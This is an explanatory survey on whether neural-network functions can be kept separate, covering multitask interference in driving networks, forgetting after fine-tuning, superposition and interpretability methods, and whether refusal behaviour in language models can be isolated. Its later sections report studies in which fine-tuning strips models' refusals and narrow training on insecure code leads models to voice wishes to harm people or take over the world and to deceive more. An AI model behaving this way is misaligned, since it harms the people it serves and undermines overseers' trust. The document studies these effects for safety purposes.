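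Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Merge*, studied UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. Its developers first train it to detect and track objects and map the road, then train it on those tasks together with predicting movements and planning. Shen and colleagues used the same number of video frames in both stages to keep the comparison fair. After the second stage, mapping had improved, but the tracking score had fallen from 0.374 to 0.354, and the tracker confused one object with another 1,381 times, up from 816.

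Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in UniAD's tracking score to its use of one list of 256 numbers for both what an object is and how it moves. They argue that predicting several seconds of movement leaves less room in the list for recognising the object. When they gave movement its own list, the tracking score barely changed between the stages, from 0.394 to 0.393. In a second driving network, SparseDrive, joint training also lowered the tracking score, but the number of confusions fell. The effect therefore depends on the network's design and on which measure is used.

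Tasks may conflict more when they are less similar. According to *UV-M3TL* (2026), combining driver-monitoring and road-monitoring tasks typically causes severe negative transfer, so few systems do it. This is similar to having a car's comfort features share a network with its emergency brake.

A shared backbone can still serve several tasks well. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained a backbone jointly to plan a path and to predict the risk of a collision. Across five test collections, the best of the network's six candidate paths was off by 0.95 metres on average, compared with 1.69 metres for a model with 34 times as many parameters. They blocked the risk head's gradients from reaching the backbone for the first 500 steps of joint training. They added two other heads with the backbone frozen, so training those heads could not interfere with the existing outputs.

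Good scores for the finished network don't rule out interference between its tasks, because they don't show how well each task would have done without the others. An improvement over separate networks is not evidence of isolation either. If sharing a backbone with a mapping task improves pedestrian detection, then detection depends on the mapping task, and a later change to that task could remove the benefit.

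### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished network by continuing to train it on new data alone. This is riskier than joint training, which keeps every task in the training data. The new gradients may conflict with the old functions, and there are no old examples to counteract the resulting changes to the weights. A sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting.

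Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, tested this on a network that controls a simulated robot arm. The network initially succeeded in 59.8 per cent of attempts across ten tasks. They collected new demonstrations for five tasks on which it did poorly, starting from moments when it seemed likely to need help, and trained it further in several ways. The table shows the best version from each training method, with 500 attempts per version.

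| Further training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New data, weights held near old values | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New and old data together | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the new data alone ruined even the tasks it was meant to improve, because the demonstrations covered only a narrow set of difficult moments and the robot lost skills it needed for the rest of the task. Elastic weight consolidation (the middle row) adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to the old behaviour. A strong penalty preserved the old skills but severely limited how much the robot could learn. Mixing in the old data worked best, but the developer must still have that data, and the method protects behaviour only in the situations the data contains.

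The same trade-off appears in driving. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports severe forgetting when developers fully fine-tune a path planner. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting overall but left the hardest cases unsolved.

Forgetting can also remove abilities that nobody thought to test. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares RecogDrive, a driving model, with the general vision-language model it was fine-tuned from. RecogDrive overlooked curbs and rocks that the general model recognised, so it planned unsafe paths. Ordinary driving benchmarks tend to miss such losses because their test scenes resemble the training scenes. Mao and colleagues therefore searched a large collection for rare objects and selected 1,000 unusual scenes by hand. A broad set of driving models showed substantial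 forgetting on these scenes. Methods that change fewer weights reduced the forgetting but led to worse driving.

The evidence from language models is milder. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of a model and a common type of further training. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before the further training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. This method shows losses that average accuracy hides, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before.

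Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model lost between 6.7 and 8.5 per cent of answers overall after being taught to follow instructions. The losses were uneven, with one of the four losing 23.4 per cent in general knowledge but only 3.9 per cent in common sense. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still hold the knowledge but fail to produce it, for instance because it answers in the wrong format. The difference matters to a developer who wants to recover the ability, but a protected function has failed in either case. The tests also mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they could miss the broad changes in behaviour that even narrow fine-tuning can cause.

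### Why engineers cannot check mitigations one by one

Standards bodies have recognised the problem. Clause 9.2.2 of ISO/IEC's technical report on using AI in safety-related systems, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), concerns the "non-separability of particular system behaviour". The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts the same text unchanged.

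In conventional safety engineering, developers list the risks and assign one or more mitigations to each. They usually design the mitigations not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. In machine learning, a mitigation may be extra training data. According to Clause 9.2.2, the effect of this data on the model is uncertain, and developers cannot test it separately for each risk. Data added later for another risk also affects the mitigations already in place.

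Suppose the camera network misses pedestrians at night. The developers add night images, retrain it and confirm that the problem is gone. They then find that it misses pedestrians in snow, so they add snow images and retrain it again. This changes the weights that solved the night problem, so the earlier test result doesn't cover the retrained network. They have to test night images again, along with everything else.

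The clause connects this difficulty with the opacity of AI models, whose inner workings are hard to understand. Opacity makes the difficulty worse, but a transparent model could have it too. In the two-weight example, every number is visible, yet the parking step still harms pedestrian detection.

The number of checks grows quickly as mitigations are added. If developers add 20 mitigations one at a time, and test the new one and all the earlier ones after each retraining, they need 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 checks, compared with 20 if the mitigations were separable. These checks still cover only the risks developers have listed.

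## Why do networks put unrelated functions in the same neurons?

Retraining a network for one function can disturb the others partly because trained networks seldom reserve neurons for a single purpose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare. Pedestrian detection draws on many features, so if some of them share neurons with features used for parking, the two functions share those neurons too.

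The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The activations of a layer with *m* neurons are a point in *m*-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space. This direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons that the layer adds to its output when the feature is present. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction. At most *m* directions can be at right angles to each other. If the network represents more than *m* features, some directions overlap and one feature changes the reading of another, as the parking signal did in the two-entry residual stream. This effect is called interference.

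### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network whose features they chose themselves. Its input is a list *x* of *n* features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

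Column *i* of *W* is the direction *w*ᵢ of feature *i*, and *W*ᵀ reads each feature along the same direction. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance the researchers gave feature *i*.

Whether the features overlapped depended on how sparse they were. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

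The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ)².

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. With the ReLU, if only feature *i* is active and at full strength, the interference with feature *j* becomes ReLU(*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds no interference, and a slightly negative *b*ⱼ also removes the interference from small positive overlaps.

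The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The table shows the readings when the active features have value 1 and *b* is zero.

| Active features | Readings of the three features | After the ReLU |
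|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half its strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and no later layer can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

### Why overlap pays

Suppose two features occur independently, each with probability *p* and always with value 1, and the network has one dimension for both. If it represents only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its average squared error is *p*. If it instead gives them opposite directions, +1 and −1, the ReLU recovers both correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. The average squared error is then 2*p*². If each feature occurs in 1 per cent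 of inputs, sharing the dimension cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

Training therefore favours sharing, even though it creates a new failure. If the first feature signals a pedestrian, the network that shares the dimension misses the pedestrian whenever the second feature is also present, while the network that ignores the second feature never misses one.

A developer could try to prevent this by weighting the pedestrian feature more heavily in the loss. In a related toy model that Shi and colleagues review, sufficiently important features get their own dimensions. But a real pedestrian detector relies on many internal features that its developers never listed, so they cannot weight each one.

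### Interference among many features

A wide layer has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. In *d* dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or 0.03 for *d* = 1,000. The number of directions that can fit with all their pairwise dot products below a fixed small limit grows exponentially with *d*.

The small overlaps add up when several features are active. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that random overlaps partly cancel because their signs are random, so *k* other active features in *d* dimensions add noise of about √(*k*/*d*). Ten other features in 1,000 dimensions add noise of about 0.1 to a reading that should be 0 or 1. If a later layer treats readings above 0.5 as "present", the noise must reach five times its typical size to cause a false detection. With normally distributed noise, this happens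 about once in 3.5 million cases. With 100 other active features, the noise rises to about 0.32 and the chance of a false detection to about 6 per cent.

These odds describe random directions. In a trained network the directions are fixed, so a scene with the same combination of features causes the same error on every drive. If ten overlaps of 0.03 all have the same sign, they add up to 0.3, instead of the roughly 0.1 that is typical when the signs are random.

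Interference is therefore small on average and largest when unusual features occur together, and these combinations are also the least tested. If two independent features each appear in one image in 1,000, they appear together in one image in a million. A test set of 100,000 images will probably contain no image with both.

Researchers have measured large interference in small networks whose features they know. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that the toy model of 2022 became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes as superposition formed. Such changes activate many overlapping features at once, so their effects on one reading add up. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attacked small classifiers that passed their inputs through a narrow layer. When they made that layer wide enough for every class to have its own direction, none of 1,000 attacks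 succeeded.

The evidence from larger image classifiers is indirect. Successful attacks followed the pattern of interference more closely as the narrow layer became narrower. For driving networks and large language models, the danger of rare feature combinations is inferred from these smaller cases. Engineers do not have a full list of such a model's features, so they cannot check every combination.

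### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "a child *and* a ball". Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this takes far more neurons than storage does. For a broad class of problems, including pairwise ANDs, *n* neurons can store exponentially many features but compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n*. With 1,000 neurons and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 100,000 features, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle every problem in the class, so a single specialised function may need fewer neurons.

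*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can use the same neurons to compute the AND of many different pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the input features and has a bias that makes it respond only when at least two of them are active, so it helps compute the AND of every pair in its subset. A later layer checks whether features A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the resulting error is small if few features are active at once.

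The small errors can grow from layer to layer. They grew too much in an earlier scheme for packing many small networks into a large one, which *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected. To limit this growth, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that round the readings back towards clean values. A network of width *d* can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5, for a wide range of depths. A safety engineer would need to know which inputs this guarantee leaves out, although they are a negligible fraction according to Shi and colleagues.

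Networks can share neurons between functions and still compute exact results. Adler and Shavit constructed networks that compute ANDs exactly and can be chained without accumulating error, as long as at most two input features are active. Allowing *k* active features makes the networks larger by a factor that grows roughly as *k* · 2^*k*, so going from two to ten multiplies this factor by more than a thousand.

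Li and colleagues have since derived sharp limits for a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of stored features. One standard they consider requires the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero, while the other requires only that the probability of any wrong output approach zero. The first is stricter because a rare case can produce many errors at once, and it requires twice as many dimensions when active features are extremely sparse. Errors cluster because the ANDs share readings. If interference distorts the reading for "child", every AND that uses it can fail together, which is a common-cause failure.

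These theorems describe weights designed by mathematicians, and training may not find such weights. According to Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. An earlier experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025) had seemed to show such sharing under squared error, but the network's advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues (2026) removed an unintended component of the task. How much computation a trained network does in superposition therefore depends on its loss and its task.

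### What sparse autoencoders reveal

If features are directions across many neurons, examining neurons one at a time will not reveal them. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations *h* recorded from the first:

*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), then *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The list *z* is much longer than *h*. Training makes *ĥ* resemble *h* while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Each column of *D* is a candidate feature direction. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 33.5 million entries in *z*. Shi and colleagues recount that some entries responded to insecure code or to deception, and that holding selected entries at chosen values changed the model's output as expected.

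A feature found by an autoencoder can seem to detect one thing reliably and still miss cases. In an autoencoder trained on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for that word responded instead. Wider autoencoders can also split one feature into several. On several common quality measures, autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. A convincing list of features is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses them.

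Even a correct list would not show that the computations are separate. The autoencoder only describes the activations, and the network still computes with the same shared neurons and weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines how this sharing affects the connections between features. In the 120-degree example, each feature should affect only its own output, so the connection between different features should be 0, but it is −0.5. Olah and colleagues call this unwanted connection an interference weight.

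In their more realistic toy model, interference weights were often as large as useful ones, so ignoring all small weights would not separate the two. They call these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. They also suggest that alignment researchers might be able to ignore interference weights as noise, though they are not fully convinced. Anyone arguing that functions do not interfere cannot ignore these weights, because they are real connections through which one function's features can change another's.

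### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for separate parts in the weights themselves, which brings it closer to the question of isolation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ,

where each *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. Training rewards a decomposition that needs few pieces at a time and whose other pieces can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

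Requiring "any combination" makes this a demanding test. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither is irrelevant.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters. Of roughly 10,000 pieces in use, only about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Partly removing the others at random raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had already reached after about 27 per cent of its training.

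They then searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces that supposedly did not matter. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, a drastic change in the output. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

Nobody removes pieces in normal use, so this is not a measured failure of the model. But it does mean that we cannot safely assume that changing a piece rated unimportant for an input will leave that input's result unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict for understanding a model, because a search can exploit faint noise in nearly inactive parts and such cases are extremely rare, but rare cases are harder to dismiss in a safety argument.

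The method has also been applied only to models much smaller than current ones. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the parts that process a chosen set of data. An engineer could in principle choose images of pedestrians, but the result would describe the parts used on those images and may miss interference from other functions that appears only on other images.

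### Doubts about superposition

Superposition is well established in toy models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also occur without it. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. Finding interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder does not prove superposition either, since sparse autoencoders can also find them in a network without it.

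Neurons can also become polysemantic even when a network has at least one neuron for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and training then preserved the arrangement. Some features may not be single directions. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, although researchers disagree about whether the circle is one feature or a compressed set of simpler ones.

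Some evidence from language models does support superposition. One toy model predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* grows, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open-weight language models. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final part of the network, so Shi and colleagues do not think the match explains how loss falls throughout the model.

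The cause of the overlap determines what trade-offs separation would involve. If features overlap because the network has run out of room, keeping the protected function's features apart requires a wider network or leaves fewer features for everything else. If they share neurons because of random starting weights, a different training method might separate them with little trade-off, and adding width alone might not help. Training networks with few non-zero weights is one way to find out how much ability is lost by separating features.

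## Is safety behaviour separable in trained language models?

A language model learns to refuse late in its training. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including about dangerous subjects. They then train it on examples of good conduct, so that it answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. This later stage, known as safety alignment, does not assign refusal to particular weights. Studies of where refusal occurs in trained models have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Some find that it depends on a small set of directions, neurons or layers, which a developer could perhaps isolate. Others find that safety is mixed up with the model's general ability.

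### Signs of a small safety component

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a model refuses. Adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) traced the ability to recognise malicious requests to a group of adjacent middle layers. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that only a small fraction of neurons are critical to safety.

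In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusal depends on a few directions in a model's weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they computed the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a refusal, and averaged the matrices *gg*ᵀ. This average, called the Fisher information, shows how sensitive refusals are to changes to the weights in each direction. Before safety alignment, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72 and 22 per cent.

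Guo and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from almost zero to 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The models could still refuse. When the researchers decoded the intermediate layers as if each were the last, refusal words still gained strength towards the end of the network, but compliance words gained more. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the number of unsafe answers without changing any weights.

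A model can detect a harmful request and still answer it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers that detect a single property from a model's activations. After fine-tuning, a probe for harmful requests still scored 0.98, but the score of a probe for the decision to refuse or comply fell sharply.

Training a small fraction of a model's parameters can also teach it to respond safely. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that safety directions look mixed together in the raw activations because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and that sparse autoencoders can separate them. They used autoencoder features to choose where safety training should start. Training 0.19 per cent of the parameters of Google's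 Gemma-2-9B this way produced safe responses 99.6 per cent of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than training all of them.

But a small change can switch on a behaviour that uses much of the network, just as a small key can start a car. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about refusal. It accepts that refusal is partly modular but does not accept that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. The location of safety behaviour isn't fixed either. The method in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually removes a model's safety neurons during training so that other neurons take over their work, which makes the model's safety less fragile.

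### Testing for a safety subspace

If safety had its own directions in weight space, a developer could stop later training from moving the weights along them. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in two of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, ranging from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They started with the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment, Δ = *W*_aligned − *W*_base. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits each matrix in Δ into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounts for. Let the columns of *U* be the *k* strongest directions. Multiplying a later fine-tuning update *D* by

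*P* = *UU*ᵀ

keeps only the part of *D* that lies along those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. They then replaced *D* with *PD* and tested the result.

If the strongest directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the harmful update and little of the maths update. The table shows three of the models with half of the directions kept. Accuracy is the share of maths problems solved, and another language model scored harmfulness from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

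| Model and measure | Aligned model | Random half of directions | Strongest half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, accuracy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.09 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 2.12 |

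The strongest directions had more effect than random ones on both measures, although they made up no more of the update's total size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, whatever it teaches. The results support the claim that the directions are not exclusive to safety, but they give weaker support to the claim that useful and harmful behaviour gain equally. In Llama 2 7B, the strongest half raised accuracy by 0.01 more than the random half did, a tenth of the full gain, but raised harmfulness by 0.52 more, almost a third of the full increase.

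A second experiment mixed harmful examples into the maths data, at 20 per cent of the total, and removed the strongest alignment directions from the resulting update. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced harmfulness about as fast but reduced maths accuracy faster, so it did not selectively remove the harmful part of the update. Restricting the removal to a single layer did not help in the one model where this was tried.

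Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. For two sets of perpendicular directions, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, containing *k*₁ and *k*₂ directions, they computed

overlap = ‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so one might expect them to share the most. In the aligned models, however, the greatest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update. Activations showed a similar lack of separation, since two collections of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

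This measure could easily miss a small safety component. Suppose each update has 100 main directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Chance gives an overlap of about 100/4,096, or 0.024. If the two updates also share one direction exactly, that adds only 1/100, or 0.01. A single refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues describe could therefore go undetected. Many of the proposed defences assume that safety has a large, separate region that developers can find by these methods, and the experiments do rule that out.

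### Safety and the language of the reply

Safety features can also be tied to a particular ability. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined three models in eight languages. At every layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. They measured the cosine between the features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

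The next table shows how this overlap changes with depth. Each figure is how many standard deviations the overlap is from that model's average, so the columns show where overlap is high within each model but can't be used to compare the amount of overlap between models.

| Part of the network | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | −0.53 | −0.59 | +0.23 |
| Middle layers | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
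| Late layers | +0.60 | +0.54 | −0.55 |

In Llama and Qwen, harm and language features overlap most in the late layers, where the safety signals are also strongest. The average cosine there is 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma it is between 0.08 and 0.13, and for six of the eight languages the harm and language sets share no features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute this difference to the models themselves, but part of it may come from the autoencoders, since they trained their own for Llama and Qwen and used Google's for Gemma.

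The overlap between safety and language features predicted side effects. Switching off the five harm features for Hindi prompts reduced harmful replies in all three models, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi, while Gemma continued to reply in Hindi. Judges rated 76 per cent of Llama's replies and 79 per cent of Qwen's as highly fluent, compared with 95 per cent of Gemma's. In an experiment with Vietnamese prompts, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced some safety features with ones found for Chinese, and the share of lines that Qwen wrote in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. Choosing safety features perpendicular to the language features kept the replies in Vietnamese, but harmful replies fell by 12.4 per cent instead of 20.4 per cent. Part of the intervention's effect evidently came from directions that the safety features shared with the language features.

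### When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

The overlaps described so far were found by looking inside models. Emergent misalignment can be seen in a model's behaviour, when training on one narrow task changes how it acts on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about other subjects. A control copy trained on secure code did not. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

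In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 5,400 code examples. They gave every model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how it would react to a betrayal. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. They counted only the difference between the secure-code and insecure-code versions as emergent misalignment, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat.

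The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. Among the open models, however, only the two largest instruction-trained ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run and seven in neither. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before their behaviour elsewhere changed, so stopping training early usually prevented the effect. That makes the problem easier to manage, but a developer needs a test that detects the change in time.

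*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, and that these rates do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once when given a few good examples, largely because the examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

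Several proposed explanations of emergent misalignment involve a component shared by many kinds of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that narrow training activates a character the model already contains. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in moderately to highly similar directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five most important positions for attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, were the same in every fine-tuned model. *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of this kind, so the cause remains open.

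If a shared component is responsible, it would be small and easy to locate but not isolated, because training the model on code would also change, through that component, how it treats people. In automotive safety terms, an update to a QM function would have disturbed an ASIL D function, even though no training example mentioned the ASIL D function.

### Freezing the supposed safety weights

Freezing weights tests isolation more directly than any measure of overlap. If a known set of weights contains the safety behaviour, holding those weights fixed while training the rest of the model on something new should preserve it. In 2024, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on harmless instruction data while freezing the neurons they had identified as safety-critical. This was not enough to preserve the safety behaviour, and they suspected that fine-tuning had created new pathways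 around the frozen neurons.

Later reports disagree about how well freezing works. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes it as effective at maintaining baseline safety, though it limits what the model can learn. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on both safety and learning. They froze different shares of the weights in a safety-tuned Llama 2 model, fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task and counted how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests, some of them disguised.

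| Weights frozen | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
| 10%, after a change of coordinates | 14.7% |

Freezing weights helped, but even with half of them frozen, almost a fifth of the harmful requests succeeded. The results also depended on which weights were frozen. In a separate comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the individual weights with the largest effect on refusals cut failures from 20.8 to 9.2 per cent, while a method that froze whole safety neurons raised them to 27.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues set learning rates separately for each method, which may explain some of that rise.

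The method in the last row of the table freezes directions instead of individual weights. If refusal depends on the sum of two weights, *w*₁ + *w*₂, freezing *w*₁ alone does not protect it, because training can still change *w*₂. If the same weights are described by their sum and difference, freezing the sum protects refusal while training can still change the difference. Kim and colleagues choose such coordinates from the activations that harmful requests and their refusals produce in each layer, then freeze the coefficients with the largest gradients for refusal.

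In the chat model, this reduced failures to 6.9 per cent, with maths accuracy of 39.0 per cent compared with 41.2 per cent for unrestricted training. This was an improvement over freezing the original weights, and it suggests that safety could look less scattered in coordinates other than the usual ones. However, it did not eliminate interference, and a sum that suits the examples used to find it may not suit other kinds of request.

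In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a depth in each of six models at which restoring the model's original activations also restored its refusals, then froze every layer up to that depth. When a few harmful examples had entered the training data by accident, freezing these layers kept refusal near its normal level in two models and preserved part of it in two others. With more harmful data, all six models lost their refusals, and the depth at which refusals could be restored moved above the frozen layers. The original location was correct for the original model, but training could also disrupt refusal elsewhere.

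Choosing harmless data that does not conflict with safety is not a substitute for freezing. Guo and colleagues found that harmless data damaged refusal to a similar degree whether it was selected at random, for high conflict or for low conflict. This differs from the first-order calculation for conflicting gradients, in which a fine-tuning task should leave refusal unchanged if its gradient is perpendicular to refusal's.

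Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. Let *P* pick out the directions in which refusal is sensitive, and let *g* and *H* be the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at the start. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved in the sensitive directions by about

−*t* · *Pg* + (*t*²/2) · *PHg*.

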